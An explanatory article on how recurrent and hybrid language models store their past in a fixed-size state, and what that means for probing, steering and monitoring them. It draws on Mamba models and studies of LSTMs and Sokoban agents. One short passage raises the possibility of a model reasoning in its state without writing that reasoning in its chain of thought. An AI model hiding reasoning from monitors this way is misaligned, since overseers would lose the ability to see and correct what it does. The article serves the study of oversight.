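# Does a fixed-size recurrent state make AI models easier or harder to interpret and oversee?

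## How attention and recurrent models carry the past forward

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. To choose the next piece, it needs a record of what came before, and the two main designs keep that record differently. A transformer, the standard design since 2017, keeps a separate entry for every earlier piece, so its record grows with the text. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size set of numbers, called the recurrent state, and revises them each time a new piece arrives. Several of the largest open models of 2026 mix the two designs.

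A fixed-size state both helps and hinders people who want to understand and supervise recurrent models. Everything a recurrent layer carries forward is in one place of known size, where an investigator can inspect, alter or copy it. But the state blends many sources into the same numbers, and it has no table of weights like the one that shows which earlier words a transformer draws on. It may also let a model reason at length without writing the reasoning down.

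Interpreting a model means working out from its internal numbers what information it holds and how that information affects its output, well enough to predict what an edit to those numbers will do. Overseeing a model means using any available evidence, including those numbers, to notice unwanted behaviour and correct or stop it. Each is possible without the other. An engineer can sometimes suppress a behaviour with an edit that nobody can explain, and a researcher can understand a mechanism in detail but have no practical way to watch for it across millions of conversations.

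### A record that grows with the text

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. In one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which has 397 billion parameters (numbers learned in training), this vector is 4,096 numbers long. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It uses those scores to pick the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process.

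Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between token positions. Each attention layer contains several parallel heads, each with its own learned parameters. At every position, each head computes a query, a key and a value vector. To produce its output for the current token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the matches into positive weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The table of these weights, with one row per token, is called the attention pattern. A researcher can see from each row how heavily the head drew on each earlier position.

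The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the computer running the model stores them in a KV cache rather than recomputing them. The cache holds one set of keys and values per past token in every attention layer, and an ordinary head compares each new query with every key in it, so longer texts take more memory and time. In VentureBeat's report on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, which are partly recurrent, the company's Kari Briski attributes their speed to the absence of "huge attention maps and key value caches" (an attention map is the same thing as an attention pattern). Many studies of transformers start from the same maps and caches that NVIDIA's engineers cut to save money.

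### A record of constant size

A recurrent layer does the same job, moving information from earlier tokens to later ones, with two short equations:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + \text{write}_t, \qquad y_t = C_t S_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the state after token $t$. The factor $A_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, and the write is what the current token adds. $C_t$ selects what the layer reads out, and the result $y_t$ goes, after some further processing, into the residual stream. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, use this form for the Mamba family of recurrent models, with one more term that passes the current input straight to the output. They also note that the residual stream belongs to a single token position while the state compresses everything up to that position, a difference that matters for anyone inspecting the model.

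The model computes $A_t$, the write and $C_t$ from the residual stream at each token. A gate is a factor that is computed from the input and sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. What the layer keeps therefore depends on the text. If a gate is 0.99 at every token, a write retains about 37 per cent of its strength after 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. If the gate is 0.999, the write retains about 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens.

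Once these quantities are known, the update is just multiplication and addition. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM also passed their state through a nonlinear function at every step, which makes any one contribution much harder to trace. In the newer layers, later steps can only multiply an earlier write by factors that the model computes anyway. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses this to predict how a small edit to the state at one token will change the model's scores many tokens later. The multiplication is exact within the edited layer as long as the text stays the same, but the prediction is approximate for the layers above, which receive altered inputs and so compute different gates.

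What separates one recurrent design from another is mostly the choice of $A_t$ and of the write.

**Mamba.** In Mamba-1 the matrix $A_t$ is diagonal, so each number in the state fades at its own rate. Mamba-2 uses a single fading rate for a whole head:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + B_t x_t^{\top}$$

The vector $x_t$ carries the content, and $B_t$ determines where in the state it goes. The newer Mamba-3 uses complex numbers in its recurrence, so the state's contents can rotate as well as fade.

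**Plain linear attention.** Here nothing fades at all. Each token adds the outer product of its key and its value, a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of the key times the $j$-th number of the value:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = q_t^{\top} S_t$$

Multiplying this state by a later query $q_t$ returns each stored value scaled by how well its key matches the query. This is close to ordinary attention without the step that makes the weights add up to one, so researchers can recover a table of token-to-token weights from recurrent layers too. But old contents are never removed from the state, so if two values are stored under the same key, a query matching that key returns their sum.

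**The delta rule.** This form removes what the state holds under a key before it stores the new value there. Gated DeltaNet, the layer in recent Qwen models, combines it with a gate. In Young's notation:

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ first fades the whole state. The layer then reads the value that the faded state returns for the key $k_t$, subtracts it from the new value $v_t$, and stores the difference under $k_t$, scaled by a write strength $\beta_t$. If $\beta_t$ is 0, the token only fades the state. If $\beta_t$ is 1 and the key has length one, the new value replaces the old one. In the general equation, the erasing is part of $A_t$ and the write is $\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$.

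Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, differs from Gated DeltaNet only in replacing the single number $\alpha_t$ with a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that such a layer can preserve some dimensions while it clears others quickly, and that it becomes Gated DeltaNet if every number in the list is the same. The write strength is still one number for the whole edit.

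Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention layers also use a short convolution to mix each token's input with the previous few inputs, which they keep in a small buffer. A model's full state is the recurrent states of all its layers plus these buffers.

### Two updates by hand

Suppose someone in a text schedules a meeting for Monday and then moves it to Friday, and one head has a 2×2 state that starts as all zeros. In this example, the key $(1, 0)$ stands for "day of the meeting", and the values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ stand for Monday and Friday. Real keys and values don't have such tidy meanings, but the arithmetic is the same.

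The first write puts a 1 in the top left corner of the state under all three rules, so a query for the day of the meeting returns $(1, 0)$, which stands for Monday. The correction then arrives under the same key.

| Rule | Top row after the second write (bottom row stays at zero) | Reading for "day of the meeting" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 1, 1 | Monday and Friday equally |
| Mamba-2 form, with a gate of 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | Friday, with half of Monday left over |
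| Delta rule, with no fading and a write strength of 1 | 0, 1 | Friday only |

An attention head would have kept two separate entries in its cache, each with its own position in the text. With identical keys, the head would weight the entries equally and return the average of their values, but both would remain in the cache.

The delta rule looks clean in this case because the keys match exactly. Keys in a trained model usually overlap in part. Suppose the second write goes in under $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has an overlap of 0.6 with the first key. The layer looks up the new key and gets back $(0.6, 0)$, a partial echo of Monday. It subtracts that from Friday and stores the difference, $(-0.6, 1)$. The state is now

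$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.6 \\ -0.48 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

A query with the new key returns exactly $(0, 1)$. A query with the first key returns $(0.64, 0.6)$, because the second write weakened Monday and mixed in some of Friday. All four numbers in the state now depend on the second token, and the 0.64 depends on both tokens. You can't tell from the matrix alone how many writes produced it. In Qwen3.5, a single head's state is a 128 × 128 matrix, and thousands of tokens may have written to it.

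### Which models have recurrent layers

Until recently, these recurrent layers were used mainly in research models. Wang and Reid experiment on Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, and Young works mostly with a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion. Companies now deploy far larger models with recurrent layers, and nearly all of these are hybrids that also contain attention layers.

Kimi K3, which combines recurrent and attention layers, was the largest such model with open weights at its release. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and offers it through the company's own apps and to outside developers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of an earlier Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters. That model used three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Moonshot's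 *Kimi Linear* reports that this mixture beat full attention in comparable training runs. K3 has nearly the same ratio, according to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that every fourth layer uses attention, with one extra attention layer at the top.

Qwen also uses the three-to-one pattern, in both its 397-billion-parameter model and its smaller 35-billion-parameter model. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the Qwen team kept this combination from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, and its preview of Qwen4 keeps Gated DeltaNet but changes the attention component. Vultr, a cloud company that hosts Qwen3.8, puts that model at 2.4 trillion parameters.

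Z.ai's documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash* confirms that the model combines linear attention with sparse attention, which reads only a selected part of the KV cache. The documentation doesn't give the number of layers of each kind. Raschka gives the split in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* and identifies the recurrent layers as Kimi Delta Attention.

NVIDIA's card for its current small model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, lists Mamba-2 layers and "select Attention layers" without giving counts (*nemotron-3.5-lightning-30b-a3b*, 2026). The earlier Nemotron 3 Nano has the same total size, and NVIDIA reports that it has 52 layers: 23 Mamba-2, 6 attention, and 23 that process each position separately. The newer model very probably has the same layout, since Wang and Reid also list 52 layers for it and fit their state-reading tool to 23 of them.

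| Model | Total parameters | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5, larger model | 397 billion | 45 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 | 3 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5, smaller model | 35 billion | 30 (Gated DeltaNet) | 10 | 3 to 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 34 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 11 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 | 3.8 to 1 |

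The makers chose these designs to make models more efficient to run. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) says the company aimed for efficiency, particularly in reasoning workloads, where a model writes out a long train of thought before it answers and a KV cache would grow with it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter hybrid produces text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 on long outputs. Not all of that speedup comes from the recurrent layers, since the models differ in other ways and NVIDIA ran its own on different serving software. The NVIDIA model was 1.6 times as fast as the larger Qwen3.5 model, which is also a hybrid. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3-Flash needs about a third of the attention computation and less than a quarter of the KV cache of GLM-5.3, a model from the same family.

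Recurrence also changes what operators have to store. When many requests begin with the same text, a server can save work by reusing its record of that text. It can cut off a KV cache at any token, but it can't recover an earlier recurrent state from a later one, so it must already have saved a copy of the full state at the point where it resumes. Moonshot AI acknowledges that Kimi Delta Attention complicates this reuse and wrote new code to support it.

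The attention layers in a hybrid make it harder to interpret and oversee in one way and easier in another. NVIDIA says the Mamba-2 layers of Nemotron 3 Super do most of the sequence processing, but every hybrid in the table also has a KV cache, and information can travel through either the recurrent state or the cache. In Z.ai's design, linear attention captures local dependencies and sparse attention fetches relevant material from the wider context. If that division holds in practice, much of what such a model takes from far back in a document may not need to pass through the recurrent state. Wang and Reid's combined reading of Nemotron 3.5 covers its residual stream and recurrent states but not its KV cache, and they call it incomplete for that reason. However, a hybrid still has attention patterns to examine in about a quarter of its sequence-processing layers, while a purely recurrent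 model has none.

### Tools, and the parts of the question

Researchers bring a handful of standard tools to these internal numbers. Most of them began with the residual stream of transformers.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, though the model may not use it.

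A lens turns a model's internal numbers into a ranking of vocabulary words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to the output of an earlier layer. The Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid extend to recurrent states, first adjusts for what the later layers do on average.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activations from a large dictionary of items, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each item will represent something a person can recognise.

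Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal numbers while it runs. Attribution estimates how much each input token contributed to an internal quantity or an output.

Whether a fixed-size state makes interpretation and oversight easier depends on the task. Reading means finding out what the state holds at a given moment, such as whether it still carries a name from the opening paragraph. Steering is harder, because an edit to the state has to change what the model does in the intended way, and a direction that works well for reading can fail for steering. Tracing means finding which tokens put something in the state. The Monday and Friday example suggests this might be difficult, since two tokens were enough to mix their contributions in a single number. An auditor who wants to certify that a model carries nothing it should not needs evidence that nothing was missed,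 so a tool that finds most of what is there may still be inadequate.

Much current oversight of AI models relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A recurrent state passes from token to token whether or not the model writes anything informative, so a model might in principle use it to carry forward a long calculation that never appears in the chain of thought.

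## The bottleneck argument and the size of the state

The case for optimism about recurrent models starts from how they compute. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, define a broad class of models by two rules: one computes the next state from the current state and the new token, and the other computes the output from the state. Neither rule uses the earlier text. Purely recurrent language models such as Mamba fit this definition if "state" means the full state, convolution buffers included. The argument then runs:

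1. The model computes its output and its next full state from the current full state and the new token. Nothing else that depends on the text enters the calculation.
2. Two texts that leave the model in the same full state therefore lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows.
3. So anything in the earlier text that can still affect the model must make a difference to the full state.
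4. The full state has a fixed, known size, and an overseer can copy it at any token.
5. An overseer who can read the full state can therefore read everything the model carries forward.

If this is right, overseers have one fixed place to look, which has the same layout after ten tokens or a million and takes the same amount of compute to check at every token. The size of the state limits how many bits of information the model can keep. A snapshot captures everything carried forward at one moment, so an auditor can store it and compare it with other snapshots.

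Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, expected a further benefit. They hypothesised that compression would make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers, though their experiments gave them only "some evidence" that the state helps. Other researchers start from the opposite expectation. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, call these models "a more opaque architecture" because they lack the explicit neuron representations that researchers study in transformers. (Their "bottlenecks" are something else: small groups of activations that carry most of a layer's information and limit the model's performance.)

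Steps 1 to 4 are sound, provided nobody feeds the old text back in as new input. The problem with step 5 is the word "read". Anyone running the model can copy the state, but the copy is a long list of numbers, and someone still has to work out what they represent.

### The same cut in a transformer

A KV cache separates past from future in the same way. A transformer computes its next output from the current token, its position and the cached keys and values, so two texts with identical caches would also lead to identical behaviour. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), a paper on improving Mamba-2, treats the KV cache as the hidden state of ordinary attention. Separating past from future therefore gives recurrent models no advantage by itself.

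Unlike a recurrent state, the cache grows and is indexed by position. The optimists want to avoid the growth, but the index helps investigators because it shows which token position produced each entry. It doesn't fully show where the information came from, since above the first layer an entry can include information that attention moved there from earlier positions.

### How large the state is

*A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) gives the size of a Mamba layer's state as the product of the model's width, an expansion factor and the number of values per channel. *Griffin* (2024) gives the size of a transformer's cache as the product of the number of layers, tokens, key-value heads and dimensions per head, doubled because the cache stores both keys and values. Mamba-1 2.8B, Mamba-2 2.7B and the transformer Pythia 2.8B can be compared directly because they are similar in size and all have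 a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide. Both Mamba models expand this to 5,120 channels.

| Model | Calculation | Numbers carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 64 layers × 5,120 channels × 16 | 5.2 million |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 64 layers × 5,120 channels × 128 | 41.9 million |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2 × 32 layers × 2,560 | 163,840 per token |

The convolution buffers add about a million numbers to either Mamba model. Excluding those buffers, Pythia's cache reaches the size of the Mamba-1 state after 32 tokens and the Mamba-2 state after 256, roughly a long paragraph. On shorter texts, the Mamba-2 model stores more numbers than the transformer, even though it is supposed to compress its input. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) reaches the same ratio by comparing layers. One Mamba-2 layer's state is as large as 128 tokens of cache in a transformer layer of the same width, and a Mamba-2 model usually has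 twice as many layers.

Pythia is also an old design with a large cache. In many newer transformers, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so the cache grows more slowly and takes more tokens to exceed the size of a given recurrent state.

The comparison with the residual stream matters more for interpretability, because most existing tools work on the residual stream. A single Mamba-2 layer's state has 655,360 numbers, 256 times as many as the residual stream at one token. The lens that Wang and Reid fit to recurrent states is a linear map from one layer's state to the residual stream. For Mamba-2, the full matrix for this map would have about 1.7 billion entries per layer, while the whole model has 2.7 billion parameters. Wang and Reid compute the sums they need directly, without constructing the matrix.

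A monitor that reads the recurrent state does need only a constant amount of computation per token. A linear probe that reads all 41.9 million numbers in the Mamba-2 state adds one multiplication for each, which is about 1.6 per cent of the computation the model already does per token. But a monitor on a transformer can also use constant computation per token. Old cache entries never change, so it can read each entry once, when the model writes it. That means reading 163,840 new numbers per token, far fewer than in the Mamba-2 state, which has to be reread in full because any token can change any part of it. The transformer monitor needs a lot of computation only if it has to consider many entries together, for instance to detect a plan whose parts are spread over a long document.

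A snapshot of the Mamba-2 state takes 84 megabytes at 16 bits per number, however long the text. Keeping one for every token of a 1,000-token conversation would take 84 gigabytes. Pythia's cache at the end of the same conversation takes about 330 megabytes and contains the cache from every earlier token. For either model, saving the text and replaying it takes much less storage, if the auditor is allowed to keep the text.

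### The limit in bits

A transformer's cache can always grow with its text, so only the recurrent model has a ceiling that holds for texts of any length. Jelassi and colleagues prove what that ceiling implies for copying. Suppose a model must repeat a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, and its state can take $|\mathcal{S}|$ distinct values. Strings that lead to the same state also lead to the same output, so the model can copy at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ of the $D^L$ possible strings. Hence

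$$\text{error rate} \geq 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}$$

If the state has fewer than $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits, the model fails more than half the time, regardless of how it is trained.

This would be a valuable guarantee if the states were small. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary. By the same arithmetic, the Mamba-2 2.7B state at 16 bits per number has room for about 43 million tokens. A 20-character password needs at most 160 bits, about a four-millionth of that capacity. The limit therefore rules out almost nothing that an auditor would worry about. An ordinary text sets a tighter limit, because the model computes its state from the text. After 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of that size, the state can't contain more than about 15,600 bits of information about what the model has read.

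Trained models store far less than the ceiling allows. Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba and Pythia models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Pythia did substantially better at every size, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, derive a formula for how many facts a simplified one-layer Mamba can recall, where each fact pairs one token with another:

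$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $N_f$ the number of facts, $V$ the vocabulary size, $D$ the model's width and $N$ the number of values per channel. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. The state has $2ND$ numbers. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 98 per cent accuracy when the state has about 65 numbers per fact. At 16-bit precision, that is roughly 1,000 bits per fact, although nine bits could specify the answer. Full Mamba models follow a similar curve and do somewhat better.

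However, an auditor can't use this lower figure as a guarantee, because it describes what training tends to produce on one kind of task, and a model could store some other kind of content more efficiently. The same research gives developers a reason to enlarge the state. The memory needed for recall rises in proportion to the number of facts, and among the trained Mamba-2 models that Koren and colleagues tested, the one with the largest state kept the most. Mamba-2's state is already eight times the size of Mamba-1's.

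An auditor also cannot assume that only the leading digits of the numbers in the state matter, because differences too small to notice in a short test can change what the model writes later. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, rounded the state to fewer bits after every generated token. A 1.5-billion-parameter hybrid with Mamba-2 layers showed no measurable loss in text prediction at four bits per number. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which uses Gated DeltaNet, rounding to eight bits barely affected prediction over 256 tokens. But its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model works through at length, fell from 60 to 34.5 per cent. The rounding errors built up over thousands of tokens, and many failed answers degenerated into repetition. When Shin kept each rounding error and added it back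 at the next step, accuracy returned to 60 per cent.

### Many features in the same numbers

The state is hard to interpret partly because of its size and partly because its individual numbers usually have no meaning of their own. Researchers generally assume that each feature of the text, such as its topic or a person's name, corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers. A model can represent more features than it has numbers if those directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this arrangement, known as superposition, in small networks. Superposition works well when few features are present at once, because overlapping directions then seldom interfere.

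Suppose a state has two numbers and must represent three features, A, B and C, with directions 60 degrees apart:

$$A = (1, 0), \quad B = (0.5, 0.87), \quad C = (-0.5, 0.87)$$

If only B is present, a reading along A's direction returns 0.5, as though A were half present. If A and C are present, their sum is $(0.5, 0.87)$, the same state that B alone produces. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, call these two problems projection interference and composition interference.

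Composition interference is less damaging to the bottleneck argument than it looks. If two different pasts produce exactly the same full state, the model will behave identically after both, so the interference does not make its behaviour harder to predict, though it does prevent an auditor from telling from the state which past the model has read. Both tasks are harder when the two states differ slightly and the model's later layers respond to the difference but the auditor's probe does not.

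In the simple recurrent networks that Sharma and colleagues study, each step multiplies the state by the same matrix, so the direction that represents a feature changes with each step after the feature appears. The network has to represent when something happened as well as what happened, a requirement that the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes. Five features that each matter for ten steps can need fifty directions, which must share the limited space in one state.

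Most of this analysis concerns states of only two numbers, and how far it applies to language models depends on the update rule. In a Mamba-2 head, an old write fades but keeps its direction. Under the delta rule, later writes can also erase parts of it, so the remaining direction depends on the words that followed. A probe trained on fresh mentions of a name may therefore work poorly on old ones.

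A state can still be decodable. In Koren and colleagues' simplified models, the raw state looks random, but projecting it through the model's own weights reveals a table of the stored facts. That decoder relies on knowledge of the task and the mechanism, which an auditor of a general-purpose language model usually doesn't have.

### Hybrids have a second channel

Paulo and colleagues excluded one hybrid model from their study because its attention layers meant it did not fit their definition of a recurrent network. The bottleneck argument does not cover hybrids either, because two texts can leave a hybrid with the same recurrent state but different KV caches, and so still lead to different behaviour. A complete snapshot has to include both the recurrent state and the KV cache, so the fixed limit in bits does not apply to the whole model.

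According to Shin's figures for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, its 24 recurrent layers hold 12.6 million numbers, and its 8 attention layers add 16,384 per token. The two amounts are equal at 768 tokens. By 32,768 tokens, the recurrent state's share has fallen to about 2 per cent of the total.

The two stores also seem to serve different functions. Shin hid a six-character code in texts of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens and asked the model to find it. The model still found the code in 96 and 100 per cent of trials, respectively, after Shin rounded the recurrent state to four bits, even though this badly damaged ordinary text prediction. Rounding the cache to two bits reduced success to 94 and 92 per cent, and to 32 and 54 per cent in the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The pattern reversed on the mathematics problems, where rounding the cache to four bits made almost no difference but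 rounding the state to eight bits caused the large drop described above.

Shin concludes that the cache limits retrieval and the state limits reasoning. The evidence for the retrieval claim is stronger. Rounding errors in the state feed into every later update, while an error in a cache entry happens once, so the mathematics result partly reflects how errors accumulate and doesn't prove that reasoning is stored in the state. The cache also matters for reasoning, since accuracy fell to 3 per cent with a two-bit cache and an eight-bit state. The retrieval results are discouraging for an overseer looking for a password or an exact quotation, because these hybrids can apparently still retrieve such details from the cache when their recurrent state is badly degraded.

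## Small recurrent networks whose states have been decoded

The best evidence that people can read a recurrent state comes from networks with at most tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than today's leading language models. Researchers have found single memory cells that track quotation marks or the tone of a review. They have also decoded plans dozens of moves long from the states of agents that play a puzzle game, and changed those plans by editing the states.

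### Single cells in character models

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in either *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) or the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). An LSTM keeps its long-term memory in a list of cells, each with its own gates. The largest single-layer network had 512 cells and about 1.3 million parameters.

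To find out what a cell did, they coloured each character of a text by the cell's value at that point and looked for patterns. One cell's value started high on each new line and fell with every character, so it showed the position in the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or became more active as code was more deeply indented. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although the training method could directly detect dependencies of only up to 100 characters.

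This evidence is suggestive but informal. Karpathy and colleagues present the cells as examples, and don't give an accuracy figure for any of them or say how many cells they couldn't interpret. They also didn't overwrite a cell to see whether the predictions changed. They do show that the LSTMs predict brackets and line breaks, which often depend on text further back, better than a model limited to the last 20 characters. *LSTMVis* (2016), which describes a tool for visualizing such states, says that recurrent networks can match quotation marks but that it is unclear whether they discover phrases, grammar or topics.

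Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracks a more abstract feature, sentiment. They trained a single-layer variant of the LSTM, with 4,096 units, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then trained simple classifiers on the network's state and checked how much each unit contributed. One unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

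Radford and colleagues then kept the unit at a fixed value while the network wrote new reviews. At +1 the network wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly complaints, though some of these still contained a sentence of praise. So the network used the unit when writing, and the other 4,095 units added little about sentiment. They did not work out what those other units stored instead.

On Yelp reviews of businesses, however, a classifier using the full state did slightly worse than a simple one that counted words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues suspect that the network had learned little about qualities such as hospitality, which product reviews seldom mention, and that its state mostly reflected the last few sentences of a long review.

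### A plan in the state of a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learned to play the game well by trial and error, with no built-in model of the rules and no search procedure. The network solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which made researchers suspect that it plans internally.

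In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan in the state of one such agent. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of an 8×8 board. The agent updates each square's numbers mainly from those of neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere. It makes three runs through all three layers, called ticks, before each move. After training on 900,000 levels, it solved 97.3 per cent of new ones.

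Bush and colleagues guessed that, for each square, the agent records the direction in which it will next push a box off that square, or that it never will. They could check this guess because the rest of the game shows the right answer. They trained a linear probe to predict "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never" for each square from one layer's 32 numbers at that square. The probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself. They trained it on 3,000 games and tested it on 1,000 others.

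In the second layer, the probe's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and is lowered by both misses and false alarms, was between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. The same kind of probe on the raw contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Giving the probe the neighbouring squares as well improved the second-layer scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. The information about a square was therefore almost entirely in that square's own 32 numbers.

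Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in a game, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. If the researchers added a wall across a route partway through a game, the agent formed a new route over the next few moves. If they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent sometimes kept to the old route.

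Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which one box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the state at squares along the short route, and at the box's starting square they added the probe's vector for the first push of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes.

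| Layer | Probe's F1 for the four directions | Successful edits | Successful edits with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan was easiest to read in the second layer, but edits worked best in the third. After a successful edit, the probe also decoded the long route from the state, so the edit had changed the agent's plan as well as its next move.

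Extra thinking time also changed the plan. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks, and the decoded plan matched its later moves better over those ticks. They also designed levels where the agent starts beside a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The trap is that pushing the first box onto the nearest target seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed two thinking steps to do so at ten squares and three at fourteen.

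The decoded plans suggest why. In the examples with the longest corridors, the agent's first plan included the fatal push. During the thinking steps, a route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the route reached the entrance, the plan changed, and the agent pushed the first box out of the way instead.

### Harder levels and direct inspection

The levels for these edits were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own agent of the same design and tested it on a standard set of hard levels. Their probe still read box directions well, scoring 0.86 and predicting at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

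Editing was less dependable. Across 24,000 test cases, edits sent the box in the intended direction 49.3 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 82.5 per cent if an edit counts as a success whenever at least one of the three alternative directions works without trapping the box. When the editing stopped, the agent usually went back to a better plan. A second probe, for the agent's own movements, scored 0.72, but edits based on it worked only 7.1 per cent of the time. A monitor could use that probe to forecast where the agent will go, but could hardly use it to redirect the agent.

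Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its decoded plan was worse than usual when these walks began and improved faster during them than at comparable moments. Making the agent take six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The walks apparently gave the agent more time to compute. Someone who watched only its moves would have seen aimless walking and missed the plan improving in its state.

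Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network without probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each layer's 32 numbers per square form 32 channels, which are maps of the whole board. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that 59 carried parts of the planned routes. Another 16 represented the next action or the positions of objects, and the researchers could not label the remaining 21.

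Editing these channels directly worked better than editing along the probes' directions. The best-case success rate rose from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent for box movements, and from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent for the agent's own movements. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict well and still lead an operator to edit some of the wrong channels.

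The researchers checked their labels by erasing what selected channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 route channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Most of the long-term plan was in the route channels, as they had labelled them, but the rest of the state still mattered. Even in a network of 1.29 million parameters, more than a fifth of the channels had no explanation after the researchers had inspected every one.

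The strongest evidence of understanding came from studying the network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights that extend a route one square at a time, and found that walls produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network, trained only on 10×10 boards, solved a 40×40 level.

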